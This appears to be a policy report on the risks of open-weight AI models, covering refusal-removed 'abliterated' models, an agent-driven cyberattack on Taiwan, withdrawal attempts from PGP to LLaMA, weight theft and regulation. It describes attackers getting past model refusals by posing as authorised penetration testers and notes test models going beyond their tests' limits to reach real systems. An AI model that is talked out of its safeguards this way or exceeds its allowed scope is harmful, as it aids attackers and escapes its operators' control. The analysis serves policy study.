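The radio station WYSU (2026) reported in May that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published in Transformer in November, gives a count of more than 6,500 for July. The July count also includes models tagged "uncensored" or "heretic", so the two figures don't measure growth between May and July.

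Tags also miss some models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, gives the example of Nous-Capybara-7B. Its makers trained an unmoderated model on data from which safety material had been deliberately removed. The researchers therefore mapped the links between models and their datasets, and used known uncensored models to infer which others were probably uncensored. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, another 2025 study, examined 8,608 repositories in search of such models.

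Heretic's creator reports that people have used it to make over 3,500 models, which have been downloaded 13 million times in total, or about 3,700 times each on average. gpt-oss-120b alone reaches 13 million downloads in a little over four months. Modified models have a large audience, but a much smaller one than the popular originals.

Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name included the words "abliterated for offensive cyber". The same uploader still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3, which refused only 7.5% of harmful requests in the uploader's own tests. Hugging Face also left up a GLM-5.3 derivative advertised as built for offensive cybersecurity, which its makers said had produced working ransomware and programs that record a victim's keystrokes.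 Hugging Face did not respond when Stokel-Walker asked why it had removed one such model and not others.

Gizmodo reports that a Palo Alto startup called Abliteration has also launched a commercial model based on GLM-5.3 without many of the usual safeguards. The company advertises it for hacking and security-testing work that other models refuse.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research (何, 2026, *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Chinese-language summary of the Transformer article). Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, agrees that security professionals can use such models to investigate flaws. But he thinks offering them to everyone creates obvious risks, even though determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, doubts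 that the benefits outweigh the risks. Weidmann may be right, but download counts can't confirm it because they don't record how people use the files.

### Why private use is hard to count

A downloaded model can run on a computer with no internet connection. People can also copy the file to other machines or post it on other sites, and those copies never appear in Hugging Face's figures.

Companies that host open-weight models for others can count the requests they handle. Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, cites a Mozilla report on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from many developers. In August, seven of its ten most-used models were Chinese and open-weight. But OpenRouter's figures leave out people who run models at home. They also leave out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the ranking probably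 overstates how much of all AI use involves open-weight models.

Good uses go unrecorded as well as bad ones. A clinic might summarise patient notes on its own server so that no outside company sees them, and it would have no reason to announce this. An attack is somewhat more likely to become public because it has a victim. Even then, investigators may learn that the attacker used AI without learning which model.

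### The attack on Taiwan's government

On August 12, 2026, the Israeli security company Dream announced that AI agents had broken into the systems of an Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. Dream had found the attackers' working files in an online archive of about 1,400 files. The most detailed account is SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026).

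The attackers built their system on two open-source scaffolds, Hermes and OpenClaw. It attacked in 12 waves over about four days in early July, with up to eight agents working in parallel on different targets or techniques. The agents mapped 21 connected government systems and guessed the passwords of 85 employee accounts, using predictable patterns based on staff numbers. Of those accounts, 84 gave access to other internal systems with no further login. The agents took more than 2,500 personnel records and then scanned suppliers, energy companies and a nuclear safety agency for similar weaknesses.

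Between waves, the agents searched security publications for techniques that suited the government's software. They also checked their own findings and discarded seven false alarms, including a suspected database flaw that turned out to be a slow email server.

In *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign*, Blanchard and Satter (2026) report that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed an attack from overseas in July and said the hackers had combined manual work with agents such as OpenClaw. The ministry's confirmation is good independent support for the basic story, but not for Dream's detailed figures. Dream sells AI defences and would not share its data with Reuters. Dream's files switch between simplified and traditional Chinese characters, which suggests a Chinese-speaking operator, but neither Dream nor Taiwan has formally named the attacker.

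Researchers noted that the campaign still required significant human work, according to CyberScoop, so "fully autonomous" is too strong a description. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep told Reuters that a capable person must have chosen the target and set the objective.

It is also unclear whether the attackers used an open-weight model. The reports establish that the scaffolds were open source, but OpenClaw can run on closed models. TechRadar (2026) refers to eight open-source AI models, but may have confused them with the eight agents. SecureWorld mentions open-source models without naming any.

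The models at first refused to carry out parts of the attack, and the attackers got around this by describing the work as authorised penetration testing, meaning an attack the target has agreed to. Someone with the weights could have removed the refusals or downloaded a model that didn't refuse. The attackers' need for a cover story is weak evidence that they were using a closed model or an unmodified open one.

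A closed model would probably have worked for the attackers too. The group that used Claude Code for espionage in 2025 succeeded with much the same story. A closed model's provider might have detected the attack in Taiwan, but it may not have stopped it in time. The attack lasted four days, and Anthropic took about ten to investigate and shut down the 2025 campaign. The main difference would have been that investigators could have asked the provider for account records afterwards.

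### The rise in attacks since September

On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a notice on attacks by AI agents, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors. The attackers use scaffolds that security professionals developed to test defences. The NCSC names six, of which Artex was attracting the most attention. Artex was reportedly involved in a breach of the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

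The NCSC is a government agency that hears directly from victims, so this is better evidence of a general trend than one security company's report. But the NCSC didn't publish the number of incidents or explain how it identified the attackers' tools.

In the notice, the NCSC attributes the attackers' lower costs largely to the wide availability of these scaffolds, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers offer access to models without the developer's permission, so at least some of these attackers could manage without open weights. Nobody has published how many use each source.

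### The marginal-risk test

Two years earlier, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues had proposed a way to judge such cases in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued that what matters is marginal risk, the risk an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models and other technology. If a search engine would help a criminal just as much as an open model, the model adds no marginal risk. They found that research at the time was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons.

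The test has six steps, which apply to the attacks in the NCSC's notice as follows.

| Step | Attacks by agents running on open models |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Criminals and state-sponsored groups use agents to find and exploit weaknesses such as forgotten keys and unprotected APIs |
| Estimate the risk without open models | People already exploited these weaknesses by hand, and attackers can buy illegal access to other models |
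| Assess existing defences | Standard security practice would prevent nearly everything the NCSC has seen |
| Find evidence of added risk | Open models are cheap, and no provider can cut off an attacker who runs one privately |
| Assess how easily people can defend against the added risk | The scaffolds are easy to detect because they make many conspicuous requests |
| State the uncertainties | Nobody has published how many attacks used open models, and future scaffolds may be stealthier |

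Open-weight models probably add risk mostly because they are cheaper to use. At the prices recorded in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, attacking 1,000 organisations would cost about $85,000 with Claude Opus and $1,190 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro did not get as far in the simulation, but an attacker looking for forgotten keys may not need the better model. Resellers using stolen accounts can also charge low prices, which would reduce the price difference.

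Open weights therefore probably lead to many more attempted attacks but few new kinds of attack. The extra attempts can still do a lot of damage. The NCSC warned that agents can find a forgotten key in minutes when it might once have gone unnoticed for years, so organisations that neglect basic security can no longer rely on attackers overlooking them.

Sexual images are a more worrying case. *Open Technical Problems* reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's test of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face. Seven would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Closed services can block such requests and suspend the users who make them. Someone who makes the images privately doesn't need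 to get past a defender, as a hacker does, so there is also less chance of stopping the harm later.

### Defence, research and private use

In July 2026, test agents from OpenAI, a closed developer, broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried commercial American models for its investigation, but their safety restrictions stopped them from analysing some of the malicious code. It then used GLM-5.2, as Axios and Hall report.

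GLM-5.2 was useful here because it rarely refuses technical hacking tasks, which is also why it worries its critics. A closed model could have done the analysis if its developer had allowed it. Some developers offer special access to people who work on defence, but a company under attack can't wait long for approval. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study offensive capabilities find such access much harder to get.

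Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stopped one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Delangue's business depends on open models, and one successful investigation is weak evidence for a claim about millions of attacks. The investigation does prove that a closed model's safeguards can hinder a victim during an emergency.

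Open models may also help defenders find flaws before attackers do. Axios reports that Z.ai credits GLM models with finding more than 2,400 software flaws, over 1,000 of which the company rates high or critical. Some were in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. This is a substantial benefit if the figures are right, but it isn't an argument for publishing the weights, because Z.ai could have run the same searches with a closed model, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos.

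Research is a stronger argument for open weights. *Open Technical Problems* credits the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Outsiders needed models whose weights they could change to test whether safeguards survive fine-tuning. Arditi's discovery also depended on looking inside models and altering them. The discovery improved researchers' understanding of refusals and helped other people remove refusals from models. He told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn" about abliterated models. 何 reports that he wants people to look for ways to customise models without removing nearly all of their safeguards.

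Ordinary private use may be the largest benefit, but it is harder to assess. A person with a local model can keep confidential documents on their own computer and carry on working if a company raises its prices or withdraws a product. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in June, its customers lost access within hours, but nobody could have cut off people running a downloaded model that way.

### Lambert's reassessment

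Nathan Lambert, an advocate of open models who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in autumn 2026 that the world "would have been more or less fine" if Claude Mythos had accidentally become an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 had since reached a similar level and its weights had been public for over a month, yet he saw little evidence that much had changed. He expected a leak of Mythos to speed up existing trends in cybersecurity without causing a sudden jump in risk.

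Then, during what people called "Black October", researchers disclosed a series of critical flaws in widely used software, and reports of hacking increased. On October 30, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it but said he was nervous about it, noted that he isn't a cybersecurity expert, and admitted that he should have defined "fine". By then he expected the software industry to go through an expensive and turbulent period, and he gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted instability without predicting disaster.

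Lambert also checked what the other side had written. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states obtained Mythos. Anthropic had said only that the fallout from such capabilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert still thinks the public and the US government got an exaggerated idea of the danger.

Doing harm with a software flaw takes more than finding it. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3 to build a working attack on Firefox, but a criminal would still need to set up a malicious website and get people to visit it. The October disclosures are not attacks either, and many of them mean that someone found a flaw in time to fix it.

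His comparison between April and the autumn is weaker. By the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, Anthropic's partners had spent months using Mythos to find thousands of serious flaws. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June. If attackers had obtained Mythos in April, many of those flaws would still have been unpatched, so a calm September doesn't show that a leak in April would have been harmless. It may instead show that keeping a model closed for several months gives defenders useful time.

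The NCSC's notice came out almost four weeks after Lambert's article. It counts against his earlier remark that little had changed, since attacks rose in the months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. But it supports his prediction of faster attacks without a new kind of danger, because the agency found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses. The timing alone doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 caused the rise, because Artex was spreading during the same months and attackers had access to other models.

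### Misuse and models acting against their operators

In all these attacks, people wanted to do harm and used a model to help. The argument about careless operators also covers models that cause harm that their operators never wanted, but there is much less public evidence of this happening outside laboratories.

The nearest cases come from developers' own security tests. Martin reports that over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during these tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys. The models went beyond the tests' limits, which is some evidence that an agent can exceed its assigned task. But hacking was part of that task, so these cases are only weak evidence that an agent would turn against its operator.

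Developers can investigate such cases because they keep detailed logs. If an agent running on a downloaded model moves money or deletes files without permission, its operator may never notice or may attribute it to a bug. Even an operator who understands what happened has little reason to publicise it. The shortage of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that downloaded models rarely act against their operators.

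The thousands of abliterated models show that many people want a model that won't refuse, but not what those people connect it to. To estimate the danger from careless operators, researchers would need to know how many people give downloaded models broad permissions and access to valuable accounts, which Hugging Face's download counts don't measure.

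## Historical attempts to withdraw released information

A developer that regrets publishing a model's weights can delete its own copy, ask hosting sites to delete theirs and threaten to sue anyone who refuses. Governments and companies have taken similar steps against encryption software, gun designs and hacking tools, usually after many people already had copies.

### PGP and US export law

In June 1991 somebody posted Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an encryption program by the American programmer Philip Zimmermann, on the discussion network Usenet. PGP scrambled a message so that only the intended recipient could read it. US law classed such strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it without a licence was a felony. Zimmermann said other people had put the program online.

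*Cryptic Controversy* (Stay, 1997) reports that a federal grand jury in San Jose began investigating in 1993 whether the worldwide distribution of PGP, an encryption program, had broken US export law. By then PGP had been public for about two years. A prosecution could have sent its author, Phil Zimmermann, to prison for 51 months and frightened other software authors, but it could not have recalled any copies.

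Prosecutors dropped the Zimmermann case in January 1996 and gave no reasons in their press release (McCullagh, 1996, *US DoJ Zimmermann Press Release*). The Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted* reports that PGP was widely used by then, and that critics thought the law unenforceable because the technology had already spread worldwide. People could also legally export the same code on paper. One prosecutor nevertheless warned against "concluding the Internet is now free for export" (McCullagh, 1996, *Re: Zimmermann case is dropped*).

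PGP was about as easy to spread as software can be, because it was small, it ran on an ordinary computer, and most people who wanted it had lawful reasons. The investigation clearly failed to stop its use. It may have discouraged other programmers from publishing encryption software, but nobody can count the programs that went unpublished.

### DeCSS

Film studios protected DVDs with a scrambling system called CSS and licensed the keys only to companies that agreed to keep them secret. In 1999 Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, worked with two people he knew only by online pseudonyms to take apart a licensed player and find its keys. They used the keys to write DeCSS, a program that unscrambles a film and copies it to a hard drive. Johansen posted it in October.

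The California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004) describes the industry's attempt to remove DeCSS from the web and how programmers responded. In November the industry's lawyers sent 66 letters demanding that websites and their hosts remove the program or links to it, and about 25 of the sites came down. By late December at least 118 web pages in 11 US states and 11 countries had carried DeCSS or links to it, and about 93 still did. When the industry's licensing body sued, programmers handed out diskettes at the courthouse and wore parts of the code on T-shirts, and some held contests for new ways to spread it.

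A California judge ordered the defendants to stop publishing DeCSS, on the ground that it contained trade secrets. The appeals court reversed the order in 2004 because it saw no secret left to protect. It left open the possibility that a secret might survive being posted online if the posting were so obscure or brief that competitors never learned of it, but DeCSS had an eager audience that republished it at once.

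A parallel case in New York went the other way, because US copyright law forbids offering tools for breaking copy protection whether or not the tools are secret. The publishers of a hacker magazine, *2600*, obeyed an order to take DeCSS off their website but kept linking to other sites that had it, nearly 500 by July 2000. They argued that banning them from posting it would be pointless because it was already widely available. Judge Lewis Kaplan (2000), in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*, replied that such a rule would reward defendants for getting others to break the law too. He wrote that a court can stop someone from burning a pasture even if a wildfire is already heading towards it. He banned the publishers from posting DeCSS or deliberately linking to it, and an appeal court upheld the ban in *Universal v Corley*.

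Kaplan's reply justifies the order, but he also concedes that DeCSS would continue to circulate. At most, some people who would have found it through *2600* might not look elsewhere. Kaplan compared publishing DeCSS to printing a bank vault's combination in a national newspaper. The bank would have to change the lock even if no thief used the combination, but the studios couldn't easily change theirs because more than five million American households owned players built for it.

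The spread of DeCSS is better documented than its use. The studios had no direct evidence that anyone had used it to unscramble a particular film and then sent that film over the internet. But one of their investigators had downloaded between five and ten films copied from DVDs, and advertisements for such films had multiplied soon after DeCSS appeared.

### The Liberator

On May 5, 2013, the Texas company Defense Distributed published files for 3D-printing the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Three days later, the State Department demanded that the company's founder, Cody Wilson, remove them along with nine sets of files for gun components. *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited* explains that the department relied on the Arms Export Control Act, the same law that covered PGP. Wilson complied, but people had already downloaded the Liberator files more than 100,000 times in two days.

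Digital Trends' *3D-printed gun schematics surface on BitTorrent after takedown order* reports that the files soon appeared on BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users' computers. The ABA Journal noted that people had also posted them abroad, where US authorities could not reach them. But Motherboard's *After 100000 Downloads State Department Orders 3D Printed Gun Files Taken Down* found no sign that anyone was printing the guns. Most people who downloaded the files were probably curious or making a point, and few owned a suitable printer. The Liberator was also a poor weapon. Other designers later published better ones, including the semi-automatic FGC-9 in 2020.

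*Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) describes how the dispute continued after Defense Distributed settled with the federal government. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue if the company kept publishing the files for the state's residents, and in November the state made it a crime to give such files to anyone there without a manufacturer's licence. The company took the files off its website and for a few months mailed them to customers on memory cards and USB drives. According to Judge Cheryl Krause in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), the company put them back online in 2020 but now screens everyone who asks for them, refusing people outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence.

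New Jersey therefore changed what one identifiable publisher does. Its law also covers other distributors, but the state would have to find them first, and many are anonymous or abroad.

Krause's court upheld the dismissal of the company's lawsuit in February 2026. It held that the constitutional right to free speech does not cover purely functional code, and that the company had not explained enough about its files for a court to tell whether they were more than functional. In April the court declined to rehear the case (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide when computer code counts as speech, and the Supreme Court has ordered New Jersey to respond (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech'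 Case*). Because people mostly run model weights rather than read them, its answer could affect how far American states may restrict their publication.

### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was a US National Security Agency (NSA) exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. It let an attacker run code on another Windows computer over a network without a password. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers got hold of it and published it on April 14, 2017.

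The NSA could not withdraw EternalBlue from the anonymous group that published it or from everyone who downloaded it. The agency reportedly warned Microsoft instead, and Microsoft released a patch on March 14, a month before the group published EternalBlue. On May 12, somebody released WannaCry, which encrypted files, demanded payment, and used EternalBlue to spread between unpatched computers. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

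Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered it, and the program turned out to stop spreading whenever it got an answer. This halted one attack but left the exploit as useful as before. In June another attack, NotPetya, also spread partly through EternalBlue and caused billions of dollars in damage.

Computer owners had almost two months to install the patch before the WannaCry attack. It protected the machines that had it, without anyone having to find copies of the exploit.

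### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced its first LLaMA language models, with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, on February 24, 2023. It offered the weights to researchers who applied for access and accepted a licence forbidding commercial use. Within a week, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Dickson's essay *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* cites the leak but wrongly calls the model Llama 2, which Meta published openly that July.

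Meta asked sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face to take down copies of the leaked LLaMA weights and tools for downloading them, and some came down. The BitTorrent copies stayed available because they did not depend on any one site. Within about a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran the smallest model on a laptop. It stored each parameter in about half a byte, so 7 billion parameters took up roughly 3.5 gigabytes. Hobbyists and researchers were soon training their own versions. Meta then released Llama 2, a stronger model, which left little reason to look for copies of the original.

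Meta had tried to limit the weights to vetted users, but each approved researcher received a complete copy. If 1,000 people hold a copy and each independently has a 1-in-500 chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is about 86%. The partners who used Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, never held its weights.

In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a strong language model called "miqu" on Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of one of the company's older models. Mensch asked for Mistral to be credited but did not press for the model's removal.

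### Stable Diffusion 1.5

In October 2022 the company Runway published the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that makes images from text, on Hugging Face. The model became one of the most popular of its kind. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that a large public dataset used to train such models contained images of child sexual abuse. It recommended that, where feasible, sites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safety measures.

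In August 2024 Runway deleted its Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 without giving a public reason. By then the weights had been available for nearly two years. Programs that fetched the model from Runway's address stopped working until someone changed the address. Other users put copies on Hugging Face, so a replacement was easy to find. The deletion would have mattered more if Hugging Face had removed those copies too.

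### How weights leak or get stolen

Runway and Meta chose to hand over their weights, but a developer that keeps its weights closed has to prevent outsiders from taking them. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights. An attacker might exploit a software flaw, use a stolen password, bribe or blackmail an employee, tamper with a supplier's equipment or get into the building.

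Nevo and colleagues defined five levels of security for model weights, based on the attackers each level should withstand. These range from amateurs to one of the most capable states running a top-priority operation. They considered the highest level unachievable at the time without help from national security agencies. For the nearer term, they recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely guarded systems, giving fewer people access and planning for disloyal insiders.

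Large model weights are slow to steal. A model with 700 billion parameters, about as many as GLM-5.3, takes up around 700 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. Copying the weights out of a company's network takes about an hour and a half at a gigabit per second, but six and a half days at a hundredth of that speed. Limiting outgoing traffic can give the company time to notice a theft. Anthropic included such limits among more than 100 security measures it announced in May 2025. It intended those measures mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, not the most capable states.

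Bengio and colleagues' review includes no confirmed thefts of models. This is only mildly reassuring, because a state that had stolen a model would probably keep the theft secret. It would also have good reason not to share the model. A secret theft would then add one operator with plenty of computing power, whereas a public leak like LLaMA's adds thousands of operators, most of whom have little.

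### What model weights have in common with earlier releases

The sizes below for language models follow from their numbers of parameters, at two bytes each for LLaMA and one for GLM-5.3.

| Released material | Size | What people need to use it | Later versions by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGP | Fits on a floppy disk | An ordinary computer | Many |
| DeCSS | Short enough to print | A computer with a DVD drive | Some similar programs |
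| Liberator files | Small | A 3D printer, ammunition and some skill | Better guns |
| EternalBlue | Small | An unpatched target and hacking skill | Self-spreading attacks |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | About 4 GB | A good home computer | Thousands of variants |
| LLaMA, largest version | About 130 GB | Specialised chips, or a powerful home computer after compression | Many variants |
| GLM-5.3 | About 700 GB | Several specialised chips, bought or rented | Variants without refusals |

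A file's size slows copying much less than it once did. Kaplan heard evidence in 2000 that sending a 650-megabyte film could take anywhere from three minutes to six hours. GLM-5.3 is about a thousand times larger, and a fast connection can now move it in a couple of hours. Developers sometimes choose distribution methods that are hard to control. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by a US government agency, mentions that Mistral published its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent.

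The need for computing power is the bigger difference. PGP ran on whatever computer its owner had, whereas many holders of a very large model have to rent machines to run it. NTIA suggests that takedown requests may therefore work better for large or heavily used models, which are more likely to depend on commercial data centres. This advantage shrinks as people compress models, as Gerganov did with LLaMA within days.

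In other ways, weights are harder to contain than the older material. Someone with the Liberator files still had to learn to print and assemble a gun, and could make only one kind. A language model has many uses, and its owner can get instructions for each from the model itself. People can also build on the weights they download, sometimes adding capabilities the developer never measured.

### Where withdrawal or control has worked

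The success of a withdrawal depends mostly on speed. If each person who downloads a file has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of reposting it, a file withdrawn after 100 downloads has about a 10% chance of being reposted. The chance rises to 63% after 1,000 downloads, and reposting is almost certain after 100,000, the number the Liberator reached.

A popular model can become impossible to withdraw within hours of its release. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published two versions of a language model called WizardLM-2, then withdrew them within about a day because they had forgotten to test for toxic output. Other people had already copied the files and put them back online. The researchers managed to withhold only a third version, which they had announced but never uploaded.

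Partial removal can still have some value. The lawyers' letters got DeCSS removed from more than a third of the sites they targeted, and Defense Distributed now turns away some people who ask for its files. Such steps mostly stop people who would give up after one failed search, which includes many casual users and possibly some careless ones, but hardly anyone determined to do harm.

Control can work even after information has escaped. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, although information about how to design them has been public for decades. In the 1960s, a US weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public sources, and they produced a credible design. In 1979, the US government got a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but it abandoned the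 case that September after a newspaper printed similar information.

The main obstacle to building a nuclear bomb is getting the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as enough to make one. Producing either takes large, expensive plants that inspectors and spy satellites have a fair chance of finding. Even this control is imperfect. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, and North Korea went on to build weapons.

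For a large model, the closest equivalent to plutonium is the chips it runs on. Restricting access to chips gives much weaker control than restricting access to plutonium, because companies sell chips in huge numbers for ordinary work and rent them out by the hour.

### What famous cases leave out

PGP, DeCSS and the Liberator became famous partly because withdrawal failed. When a company deletes a file before anyone copies it, there is usually no lawsuit or news story. If 90 of 100 attempts succeeded quietly and the other ten failed and ended in court, someone who studied only the court cases would conclude that withdrawal never works. These cases therefore can't show how often withdrawal succeeds.

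These cases are better evidence about popular material than about obscure material. The files survived because they were easy to copy, many people wanted them, and some people spread copies specifically to defy the attempt at withdrawal. All of this is also true of a widely used open-weight model. An obscure model with a few dozen downloads may be much easier to withdraw, but it is also less likely to matter.

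### When released material stops being useful

Released information can become less dangerous even when nobody can withdraw it. EternalBlue became less useful as more computers received the patch, although it kept working for years on the ones that didn't. DeCSS can still unscramble a DVD that uses CSS, but it matters less now that most people stream films.

Language models, by contrast, lose their value as better ones are released. The first LLaMA was among the best models a hobbyist could run in early 2023, but today almost anyone would choose a newer one. LLaMA can still do everything it could do in 2023, but its marginal risk has fallen almost to zero. Removing every copy now would not make the world safer, because better models are freely available.

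A patch also does less against a model than against an exploit. Microsoft had to fix only one flaw to stop EternalBlue, but a model that can find flaws may find another after each patch. It becomes less useful to attackers only as software in general gets more secure or as defenders use stronger models to find the flaws first. Defences against biological weapons improve more slowly. If a published model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen, it would remain a threat until vaccines, checks on DNA orders or other protections caught up, even if better models had come out since.

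## Controls that remain once the developer has none

A downloaded model still needs processors, and it needs accounts with email companies, banks and websites to do much beyond its operator's own machines. The companies that supply these can refuse to do so. Governments can also restrict who can buy chips, or act before the weights are released.

### Before release

Before a release, the developer or a government can test the model. The developer can also decide not to publish it, or release it in stages to keep the ability to undo a mistake. *Open Technical Problems* gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outsiders found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

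Staging a release makes lawful users wait, and it only catches problems that appear during the delay. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, which gave the British and American institutes time for a few hacking tests. Neither institute could have stopped the release, whatever it found.

The US government has a review process, but it leaves out open weights. Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* that a presidential order in June asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release. The process is voluntary, and Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) adds that the order gave the government no authority to block a launch.

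In August the White House showed companies the details of its AI vetting plan, which exempts open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) cites people familiar with the plan, who said that it covered only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and that an exempt open-weight model might face review after a later breakthrough. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders couldn't check exactly which models it exempts.

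The exemption for open-weight models seems backwards on safety grounds. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so testing before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. The best defence of the exemption is that the strongest open-weight models in August were Chinese and outside the process anyway.

Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the government should include open-weight models in its AI risk reviews and ban those that fail. The article quotes an objection from the AI reporter Tony Peng that a US ban would stop only law-abiding Americans, while bad actors abroad would still download the files. Peng is right about models already published abroad. His objection is weaker against a rule that stops an American developer from publishing a model, because the weights would not be available to download.

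An American rule of this kind would probably be challenged in court. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends that any licensing system include speech protections regardless.

Beijing's decisions may therefore matter more than Washington's. In July, Uren reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that China was apparently weighing export restrictions on its AI technology, including open-weight models. That month Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source, and some observers took this as settling the matter. Webster points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that Xi called for "security and controllability" in the same speech, and thinks China has not yet decided how to balance the two.

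### Laws on publishing a model

The EU, California and New York all let developers publish weights without asking permission, but they require some developers to assess the risks first.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation, but exempts those who publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. They lose the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are public. The European Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but if the weights have been published, the developer could take down only its own copy.

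A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply with the Act. *Beyond the Binary* explains that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, so the code encourages their developers to focus on safeguards before release, on documentation, and on warning people who build on the model.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model, so it applies to open weights. These developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties on large developers from January 1, 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

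The reporting duties work poorly for downloaded models, because a developer can't report an incident it never hears about. The thresholds can also miss capable models. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's, although V3 was among the best open-weight models at its release in December 2024. The Commission can designate models below the EU's threshold, but only if it knows about them.

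### Sites that host weights or run models

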